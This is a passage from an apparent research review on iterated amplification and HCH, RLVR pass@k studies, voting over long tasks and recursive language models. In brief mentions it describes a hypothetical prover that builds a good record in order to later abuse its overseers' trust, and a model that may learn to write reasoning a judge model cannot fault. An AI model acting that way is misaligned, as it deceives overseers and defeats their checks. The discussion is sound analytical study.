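Dai, also replying to Zhu, guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover, which he thought was plausible, though it might take a great deal of computation. Christiano had assumed that HCH running for kN steps, for some small k, would be better informed than any computation it could run in N steps. Dai thought the number of steps needed could easily grow faster than in proportion to N. If k is 10 and N is a million, kN is 10 million steps, but if the number needed grows with the square of N, it is a trillion. Dai worried that a method requiring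 its overseers to understand everything would be a slow way of programming by hand, and so unable to compete with ordinary machine learning.

Christiano answered that the overseers needn't understand everything. They can use an intuition because it has worked. If proofs keep confirming a prover's guesses, the overseers have reason to believe its next one. This becomes a problem when the prover knows something its record doesn't reveal, such as a plan to earn trust and later abuse it. Dai pointed out that a good record fits two explanations equally well, that the prover is always right or that it is right only where people can check. Christiano thought the second probably wasn't catastrophic unless the prover was actively working against its overseers. However, a group that relied on false but uncheckable guesses could still stop becoming more capable.

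### The infinite bureaucracy

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, in what he described as a deliberately uncharitable rant. He said his considered views were kinder. His main evidence came from ordinary work, such as a business owner and her lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract than an owner who knew the law herself, even if the lawyer was honest and the owner patient. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem. He also cited an experiment in which people passed programming puzzles along a relay, with poor results.

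According to one engineer, ten people on a technical team can design a better device than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip may be to discover that the customer never needed the feature. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would not know enough about the other parts to notice such fixes. A group can always match an individual by letting one member do the whole job, so the question is whether it can still do so when every member gets only a small piece.

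Shah thought copies of a model had large advantages over office workers. The copies could share a goal, and developers could design an elaborate protocol once and reuse it for every copy, whereas a company has to teach each employee. A tree in which everyone asks two sub-questions also reaches about 2¹⁰⁰ members after 100 rounds, far more than any organisation has tried. Wentworth accepted the advantage of designing the protocol once, and thought researchers should test it on people. He was unimpressed by the tree's size because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

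Dai, although sceptical of HCH, also challenged the comparison, arguing that economists usually explain inefficiency in firms by people's differing interests, a problem that copies with one goal wouldn't have. Wentworth replied that working out who contributed what is difficult even among people who want the same thing. He had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people whose staff seemed well aligned. Another participant described housemates who trusted each other but spent hours each week early in the pandemic negotiating rules. Most of the arguing stopped when they began charging each other a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid, because they no longer had to work out what each activity was worth to everyone else. Dai answered that HCH has unlimited free labour for working such things out.

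Wentworth's other worry was that the tree would select for persuasive messages. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is compelling, the next worker passes it up. If one in a million workers in a tree of 5.2 billion writes such a message, there will be about 5,200 of them, and the ones workers are most inclined to pass on are the most likely to reach the top. This can happen even if every worker is honest. Wentworth was more optimistic about groups that could run experiments, because experiments can expose false messages.

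Office life is good evidence about people who have had little practice with a method, but copies of a model could rehearse one many thousands of times, which no company can do. The comparison is therefore weakest for protocols and office politics. The example of the laser and the algorithm is stronger, because a team can't learn from rehearsal which parts of a new design will affect each other.

### What thinking can't supply

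Perfect copies with a perfect protocol would still have only the evidence they started with. One of the replies to Dai thought this was the main bottleneck for HCH. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, has an exact version of the claim. Let W be the state of the world, D the data that a reasoner has about it, and f(D) whatever the reasoner works out from the data. Then

I(W; f(D)) ≤ I(W; D)

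where I is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. No calculation on D can tell the reasoner more about W than D already does.

By this measure, however, solving a puzzle achieves nothing. Suppose someone learns that 8,633 is the product of two primes. In Shannon's sense, no uncertainty about those primes remains, because only 89 × 97 works. A person who hasn't done any division yet still doesn't know them. There are 24 primes small enough to be the smaller factor, and if she considers them equally likely, her uncertainty is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. After some long division it is zero. The reply to Dai used a measure called V-information to describe this kind of progress. If V is the set of prediction methods that a reasoner can actually use, then

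I_V(D → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | D)

where the first term on the right is the lowest average error, in bits, that any method in V achieves when predicting Y without the data, and the second is the lowest with the data. For someone unable to divide, 8,633 carries almost no usable information about its factors. Writing 89 beside it makes all 4.6 bits usable. Reasoning can raise usable information until it reaches Shannon's limit, and can't raise it further.

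In mathematics that limit is far away. The axioms and definitions determine whether a proof is valid, so a group of copies can go on discovering theorems without making new observations of the world. The group may still get stuck because a proof is too long to find, or because the axioms don't settle the question.

Weather is very different, because small errors in measurement grow. If an error δ doubles every τ days, a forecast stays within a tolerance Δ for

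T = τ · log₂(Δ / δ)

days. Suppose errors double every two days, the thermometers are accurate to 0.1 degrees, and a useful forecast may be off by 3.2 degrees. Then T is ten days. A better reasoner can improve the equations or suggest where to put the next weather station. Once the equations are right, though, no amount of thought extends the ten days with the same readings. Thermometers a thousand times more accurate would extend it by about 20 days.

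Theory determines the answers to many questions that would take an enormous amount of computation to deduce. The laws of quantum mechanics fix how much sugar dissolves in a litre of water, but it is much easier to add sugar until no more dissolves. According to the reply to Dai, getting more evidence often takes far less compute than working the answer out. A company facing such a question would rationally choose measurement over more copies, even if the copies would eventually have deduced the answer.

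Christiano had accepted from the start that a group could lack knowledge. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, he wrote that amplification was meant to produce a good policy for handling data as they arrive. The group could ask for an experiment and then reason well about the result. Wentworth noted that what people already know about the world contains far more evidence than any single experiment. A model trained on trillions of tokens may hold the pieces of many discoveries that nobody has yet put together, in which case the shortage of evidence would matter only much later.

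So thinking alone can't make a reasoner arbitrarily capable in every subject. That answers Dai's question as he worded it, but not the question of whether today's models are near the limit. RLVR in mathematics is subject to the same limit, because a proof checker computes its result without measuring anything in the world.

### What each diagnosis predicts

If language models are the problem, better ones should gain more from amplification. Researchers can test this by running the same number of copies of each successive model for the same time, on problems that a single copy of that model usually fails. The group's advantage over a single copy should grow, or last for more rounds, as models get better at remembering their own work and recognising good ideas. Higher single-copy scores wouldn't be enough to show this, because RLVR or more pretraining could raise them while the group's advantage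 stayed the same.

If human reasoning is the problem, a tree of people working without a model should have the same trouble, even in mathematics, where evidence isn't scarce. If the tree fails when each person has ten minutes but succeeds when each has a week, that would support the commenter's worry about catching up. If it still fails with a week each, after plenty of practice with the protocol, that would be much stronger evidence for Wentworth's view.

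If the limit lies in reasoning itself, amplified models should get far in mathematics but stall in subjects such as medicine and weather forecasting, however good the copies are. New measurements should let them make progress again. A group of copies that also stalls in mathematics, or that can't use the new measurements, is limited by something else.

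## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacks

A model that reliably solves a problem after reinforcement learning may have solved it before, but only once in a thousand tries. If RLVR only makes such rare successes reliable, pretraining sets the ceiling on what a model can do, but not if it also adds new abilities. The same question arises for any method that trains a model on its own best answers, including iterated amplification.

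### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score on a test is the average over all the problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 1 percent and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. Training then raises the success rate on one problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the other to zero. Pass@1 jumps to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls to 50 percent, because no number of attempts will now solve the other problem. The two models draw level at about 69 attempts, and after that the base model is ahead.

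Since p is unknown in practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For example, if one sample in four is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 percent.

A high pass@k doesn't make a model useful unless something can pick out the correct answer. Researchers use large values of k to find out which problems a model can solve at all.

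### The base model catches up

Much of the current dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, each against a version trained with RLVR. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

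The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME lost their lead. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23.

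Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 150 steps, the trained model had more than doubled its pass@1 and lost less than one point of pass@256. Some models trained with other reinforcement learning algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256. The clear drop in pass@256 came later, when most of the improvement was on the training problems. So this run is better evidence about training for too long on too few problems than about RLVR in general.

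It also shows that RLVR can have a lot of room to improve a model even if it only makes existing abilities reliable. The best algorithm reached about 28 percent on the test problems with one attempt, while the base model reached 69 percent with 256, so this model still had some 40 points to gain.

To check whether the trained model's reasoning was new, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model predicted it, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. On two AIME problems, the base model predicted the trained model's responses about as well as its own more typical ones. They concluded that the base model was already very likely to produce such reasoning, but an average over tokens can't establish that. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and depends on one step to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That step raises the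 perplexity by only about 1.4 percent, yet the base model would almost never take it.

Distillation had a different effect. The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1's reasoning, and it scored well above its base model however many attempts both had. A student model can learn steps from its teacher that it would never have tried on its own. But DeepSeek had trained R1 itself by reinforcement learning from a much larger base model, so this result doesn't show where R1's own abilities came from.

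### Solutions the model never samples

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a theoretical reason to expect a ceiling. They define a model's support as the correct answers to which it gives a probability above zero. In RLVR the model learns from answers it has sampled itself. It can't sample an answer with zero probability, so that answer never earns a reward and its probability stays at zero. By this argument, training can shrink the support but never expand it. *On the Limits of RLVR* makes the same argument in stronger terms and calls RLVR a "conservative reweighting mechanism".

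Real language models never give any answer zero probability. They turn a score z for each possible token into a probability with the softmax function,

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

and an exponential is always above zero. Every possible text is therefore in the support of every model, including all the proofs nobody has found yet. Taken literally, the theorem rules out nothing.

Wu and colleagues therefore also use a threshold ε, below which a solution is too rare to turn up in training. Training could still help such a solution indirectly, because when it makes sampled wrong answers less likely, everything else becomes slightly more likely. They show that this effect can multiply the probability of an unsampled solution by at most

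exp(2ηTK)

where η is the size of each update, T the number of tokens in the solution and K the number of updates. They treat the result as negligible because they let ε shrink toward zero. But with η = 0.00001, 5,000 tokens and 1,000 updates, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A limit that loose would allow a one-in-a-billion solution to become a near certainty.

The argument also leaves out generalisation. A network uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on one can change what it does on another. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It finds the whole solution about once in 10 billion tries, which is too rare to be rewarded in training. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 80 percent, the model finds the whole solution in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its attempts. It can now solve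 a problem that it practically never solved before, although it could already get each step right some of the time. It seems reasonable to call this a new ability, since mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known steps.

Wu and colleagues found gains of this kind, but only rarely. The table counts the problems that each model solved both before and after reinforcement learning, only after it, or only before it. Most models had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts at each problem, and OLMo 2 had 256.

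| Model after reinforcement learning | Solved by both | Only after | Only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

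Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a problem about once in 4,000 tries, whether it succeeds within 4,096 attempts is largely luck. Luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain the difference between 16 and 23 for Phi-4, but not the difference between 48 and 175 for ProRL.

The study also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, starting from the same Qwen model. With 256 attempts at each Minerva problem, the base model solved 63 percent of the problems, the model trained on worked solutions 67 percent, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 55 percent. The results on AIME were mixed, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one extra success adds more than 3 points. Overall, the comparison supports the finding about distillation. Worked solutions can contain steps the model wouldn't have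 tried, whereas reinforcement learning has to start from what the model already does.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer by luck, and a large k gives it many chances. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one of these numbers at random would have a pass@1,024 of

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent, without doing any mathematics. At 8,192 attempts, it would score 99.97 percent. Several of the models that Wu and colleagues tested scored 100 percent on AIME 2025 with that many attempts, both before and after reinforcement learning. At that point the test can't tell a good reasoner from a persistent guesser.

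To check whether the base model was just guessing, Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves. They removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, which left 18. They then looked at the problems that each model solved, but in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts. The base model had seven of these. Leaving out one unclear case, it reasoned correctly at least once on five of the other six. The trained model had six and reasoned correctly on four. So guessing doesn't explain away the base model's successes, but these are very few problems on which to compare two models.

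Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution several times, and the researchers inspected doubtful cases by hand. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems.

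The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training text. The difference was smaller on two easier tests, and there was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or had been trained on them. They attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch between its physics questions and the purely mathematical training problems.

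They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 percent, and the model reasons correctly in a tenth of its attempts. The average reward is then

0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.27

Correct reasoning earns 0.9 on average, well above 0.27, while flawed reasoning earns 0.2. Training therefore favours correct reasoning overall, though it also rewards individual lucky guesses. These guesses persisted when the researchers repeated the training. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but on a typical question about 30 percent of the correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. RLVR could no longer fix this, because every answer now earned the same reward.

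Another experiment tested the quality of the reasoning without relying on the DeepSeek model's judgement. The researchers trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions, some written by the base model and others by the model at later stages of reinforcement learning. Copies did better on AIME when their solutions came from later stages, and those that imitated the finished model's solutions matched its pass@1. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced better training data than the base model's own correct answers. This makes it less plausible that reinforcement learning only made the model produce the same solutions more often, though it doesn't prove that the base model could never have written the better ones.

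This is the best evidence that the crossing curves understate what RLVR does. Its main weakness is that the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, may miss mistakes more often in fluent solutions than in messy ones. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have learned to write reasoning in which the judge can't find an error.

Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron 7B kept its advantage over its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, at up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models with 2,048 attempts and found that AceReason-Nemotron did slightly worse than its starting model, scoring 62.5 percent against 62.8 on one version and 63.4 against 64.1 on another, a net loss of one problem on each. In both studies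 the models are close when given many attempts, and details such as the sampling settings could decide which one comes out ahead.

### Whether longer training helps

NVIDIA researchers proposed in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) that most experiments had ended too soon. Wen and colleagues summarise their view as being that earlier researchers may have trained on a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. The ProRL team trained a small model for much longer on several kinds of task and took measures to keep its answers varied. They reported new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss on pass@k.

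*The Invisible Leash* is largely a re-examination of the ProRL model, and four of its seven authors had also worked on ProRL. Its results are less favourable than ProRL's, partly because of how it marks answers. The ProRL model had been trained on the answer format of Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles, while its starting model often broke the format's rules. Asked for the prime factors of 561, the starting model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17", and the checker would reject it for repeating the question. It also put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. Once Wu and colleagues corrected for these formatting errors, some of ProRL's apparent advantage disappeared.

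ProRL still made real gains on a few puzzles with many small parts, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. Wu and colleagues think the starting model could already do the parts and that reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, as in the ten-step example. Teaching a model to combine skills may be the most useful thing RLVR can do for someone who wants it to solve longer problems.

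But longer training isn't always better. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLVR for 300 steps. Its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88 to just under 80 percent, with most of the loss in the second half of the run. Long training probably needs the wider range of tasks and the measures that ProRL used to keep answers varied, and even ProRL lost more problems than it gained.

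### Starting RLVR from a different place

A model trained with RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but supplying a few correct solutions can help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave five models 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems at the edge of their ability. They trained each model on between 20 and 43 worked solutions from a teacher, nearly all to such problems, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

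In 538 cases, a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these. Judging from the published totals, the starting models solved about 38 problems that the trained models didn't. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate as high as 1.2 percent, so some of the gains could be luck. But luck alone wouldn't produce six times as many gains as losses.

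The starting scores are harder to explain. One of the five models is the DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues relied on to mark AIME solutions. In this study it solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt, and only 15 percent of MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Wu and colleagues measured 85 percent on MATH500 for a DeepSeek model less than a fifth of its size. Most likely, the sampler cut off many answers or the marking program couldn't read them. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish in time and in the right format. The reported numbers are also not fully consistent. For one Qwen model, the test scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the study counts 86.

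Even if the gains are real, they don't show what RLVR can do by itself, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the starting model and with ordinary RLVR, but not with a model given the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that a developer may need only a few dozen examples to make RLVR work on problems where it would otherwise waste compute.

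The effect of RLVR also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, which the researchers pretrained themselves so that they knew exactly what data it was trained on. They saved copies of the model during pretraining and gave each copy one of three kinds of further training: RLVR, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, or fine-tuning followed by RLVR.

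After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised the model's pass@1 on a set of school arithmetic problems from about 2 to 18 percent. Pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when RLVR directly followed pretraining, but when the model was first fine-tuned on the same questions, RLVR raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, leaving it little to discover during RLVR.

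This could reconcile some of the conflicting results, since many of the models in other studies had already learned from worked solutions before RLVR began. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out a later crossing, which in other studies sometimes came only after hundreds of attempts. RLVR also never caught up with fine-tuning on harder competition problems. For the earliest copies, the result depended on the random seed, and the researchers reported the best of four runs. So the experiment shows that RLVR can broaden what a barely trained model does in 32 attempts, but not that it can replace good examples. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2025 controlled study in which Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue stress choosing problems at the edge of a model's competence.

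### Getting similar gains without training

If RLVR mostly makes good solutions more likely, it should be possible to find those solutions in the base model directly. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They left the model's weights unchanged and sampled complete solutions in a way that favours those the model already considers likely. If the base model gives a solution y the probability p(y), their method aims for

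p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

with α above 1. Suppose the correct solution has a probability of 2 percent and 98 wrong ones have 1 percent each. With α = 4, the correct solution has a weight of 16 against 98 for all the wrong ones together, and its probability rises to 14 percent. The method needs no checker, but it uses much more inference compute, because the model has to generate and revise many candidate passages.

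Karan and Du report single-attempt results close to those of reinforcement learning on several tests, and sometimes better. Where the results match, the gain from reinforcement learning is not evidence that it added an ability. But their method can't help when the model gives a wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one. If the correct solution has a probability of 0.5 percent and many wrong ones have 1 percent, raising α makes the correct solution even less likely relative to the wrong ones. RLVR can still help, because the checker rewards the correct solution whenever the model produces it.

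### Small models and frontier training runs

These experiments used models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and mostly short training runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion parameters, and leading developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Small models have fewer useful abilities to combine, and training on a few thousand mathematics problems does little to push them toward unusual approaches. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RLVR could eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

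Many of the "base models" had also already benefited from reinforcement learning. ProRL, Skywork-OR1 and AceReason-Nemotron started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1, so some of those models' abilities came from R1's RLVR. Comparing them with their later versions shows what further RLVR added, but not what RLVR can add to pretraining alone. This may be one reason the gains in Wu and colleagues' table are so small.

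For small open models and standard recipes, the evidence suggests that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, while losing some rare solutions. The evidence that it never does more is weak. Large-k tests count lucky guesses, the support theorem doesn't apply to real models, and ProRL and the imitation experiment both suggest that some of what RLVR produces would be very hard to get from the starting model. Pretraining also doesn't completely fix the ceiling, because a few examples from a better model can raise it.

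### An experiment that could settle it

A leading developer could settle much of this by testing checkpoints it already has, one from after pretraining and one from after reinforcement learning, on problems too recent to be in either one's training data. The problems should have answers that are impossible to guess, such as programs that must pass hidden tests or proofs that a proof assistant can check. A few worked examples in the prompt would keep the base model from failing because of formatting. Running the base model twice would show how many gains and losses come from chance.

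The number of attempts matters most. If the base model fails a problem 100,000 times, its success rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. Testing 100 problems this way, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, would take 100 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of a large training run. If the base model failed all 100 problems and the trained model solved half of them on its first try, it would make little sense to say that RLVR had only selected from abilities the base model already had. If the base model solved nearly all of them at least once, the case that pretraining limits what RLVR can achieve would be much stronger. Publishing the checkpoints would let outsiders repeat the test and examine the solutions to see whether the trained model had found a new idea or combined steps the base model could already produce.

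## How far models get by dividing problems and running many copies

In RLVR, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Copies of the model might still solve it together by splitting it into parts that each copy can already do. The amplification step depends on this working, and Ought first tested the idea with people.

In Ought's relay experiments, programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing short programs. Each person had ten minutes to read what the others had left, make some progress, and write notes for the next person. Wentworth cited the relays' poor results as evidence against HCH. Everyone after the first person had to spend part of the ten minutes catching up.

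Ought's later experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), removed most of that overhead. Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews, some true and some false. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was valid. Participants exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step. But they disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought expected larger argument trees, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to help.

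No group of people outperformed a capable individual in either experiment. But both experiments were small and the participants had little practice, so the results are weak evidence about copies of a model that can repeat a procedure a million times.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model do roughly that. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves. Earlier researchers had found that leading models, working alone, usually managed five or six disks but failed completely with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

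They made every move a separate task. Each call to the model contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model returned one move and the new position, which went into the next call.

For each move, the system sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

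1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose the model makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without a mistake. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. The system solved the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

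The formula also explains why they split the task so finely. If each call had to produce m moves in a row, the copies would rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the cost would rise in proportion to 1/p^(m−1). With p at 99 percent, 100 moves per call would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and 1,000 moves per call by about 23,000.

Voting works best when mistakes are mostly independent, as they were here. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong in both. Shared mistakes appeared in the full puzzle, often in long, confused answers. The system reduced them by throwing away any answer that was over 750 tokens or badly formatted.

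One move still required 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some copies misread the first number on a list as the top disk. They then moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. Two groups of copies made this wrong move but wrote the resulting stack in different orders, so the system counted their votes separately. The right answer won, but its lead would have been smaller if the mistaken copies had all written the stack in the same order.

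This is strong evidence that voting can control errors over a very long task, but the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task themselves. They point out that models usually suggest the same strategy when given none, so supplying it helped less than it might seem. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes finding a good way to divide the problem.

In a small additional experiment, the model itself chose how to divide the problems. One copy proposed how to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the copies solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. However, the model did not have to discover how to divide up multiplications, because schools have taught this for centuries.

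The puzzle also avoids the problem that worried Christiano's critics, because the position of the 20 disks sums up all the work so far, and each worker in the Hanoi chain can read it in a few seconds. Nobody knows how to summarize a half-finished scientific theory so briefly. Voting works only if each copy is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, so it can't help with a step that most copies misunderstand.

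### How earlier mistakes cause later ones

On most long tasks, a model has to read its own earlier work, including any mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were given a correct plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models still failed when the task was long enough. They also made more mistakes when the record of their earlier steps contained some. Larger models were also affected by earlier mistakes in this way, but models trained to reason before answering were not.

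This matters for voting because copies that read the same flawed record become unreliable together. A majority of five copies that each err 1 percent of the time is almost never wrong. If a flawed record raised each copy's error rate to 30 percent, the majority would be wrong about once in six votes. Hiding the record, as in the Hanoi puzzle, avoids this if the copies can work from a short summary of the current state. But if the summary is wrong, every later copy starts from the mistake.

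Ord had earlier proposed a simple model of failure on long tasks, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. If h is the length of task it completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with an h of 70 minutes would then complete one-minute tasks 99 percent of the time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Tremlett and Ord (2026) mention a later analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. Ord found the analysis pretty convincing. It doesn't rule out the effect of earlier mistakes, because agents that get far into a task may have been given an easier one.

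A falling failure rate hurts amplification in one respect. If two agents have the same h, the one that tends to fail earlier is less reliable on short tasks, and a tree needs nearly every short task to succeed. It is unclear how reliable agents are on short tasks, because Hamilton's and METR's estimates of the task length that agents complete 99 percent of the time differ by a factor of 20.

### A model that calls itself

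A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. When a task outgrows the window, developers commonly use compaction, in which the model replaces earlier text with a summary. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method closer to Christiano's tree. The long input stays outside the model, in a programming environment, and the model writes code to look at parts of the input, divide it, and call itself on the pieces. For example, to find which of a thousand contracts contain a certain clause, the model could give each contract to a separate call and collect the answers.

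*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) contains a precise description of what each call can read. If x is the complete record of the work so far, the model reads only Π(x), where Π is a rule that selects the visible part. Applying the rule twice changes nothing:

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

In a recursive model, Π returns the active frame, which holds the current sub-problem and the work on it. When a call finishes, its parent receives the answer but not the reasoning behind it. Similarly, a worker in HCH sees only its helpers' answers. Compaction and search are other choices of Π, so researchers can compare all of these as rules for what to leave out.

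Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task with long inputs. It handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model's context window. With GPT-5, its median improvement was 26 percent over compaction and 13 percent over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at a similar cost. It beat CodeAct, another system in which the model writes code, by 130 percent, even though CodeAct could also make sub-calls. So calling copies can't explain the whole gain. Keeping the input out of the model's context probably mattered a great deal.

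Unlike in the Hanoi experiment, the model itself chose how to split the tasks here. The gains over the strongest alternative are modest, and they come from tasks that are hard because there is a lot of text to read. Someone who can read one contract can read a thousand, though the work is tedious. Spreading a problem over more model calls may not make it easier if it is hard because it needs a new idea.

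Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way. The trained model did 28 percent better than the original at the median and came close to plain GPT-5 on three of the tasks. It learned to run the recursion well, whereas distillation in Christiano's scheme is meant to produce the same answers without the recursion.

### Hundreds of agents on one program

Agents are models that use tools and work through a task over many steps. In 2026, Cursor had groups of hundreds of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and couldn't see the original code or its tests. Cursor graded the result on millions of database queries with known answers, a test the agents didn't know about.

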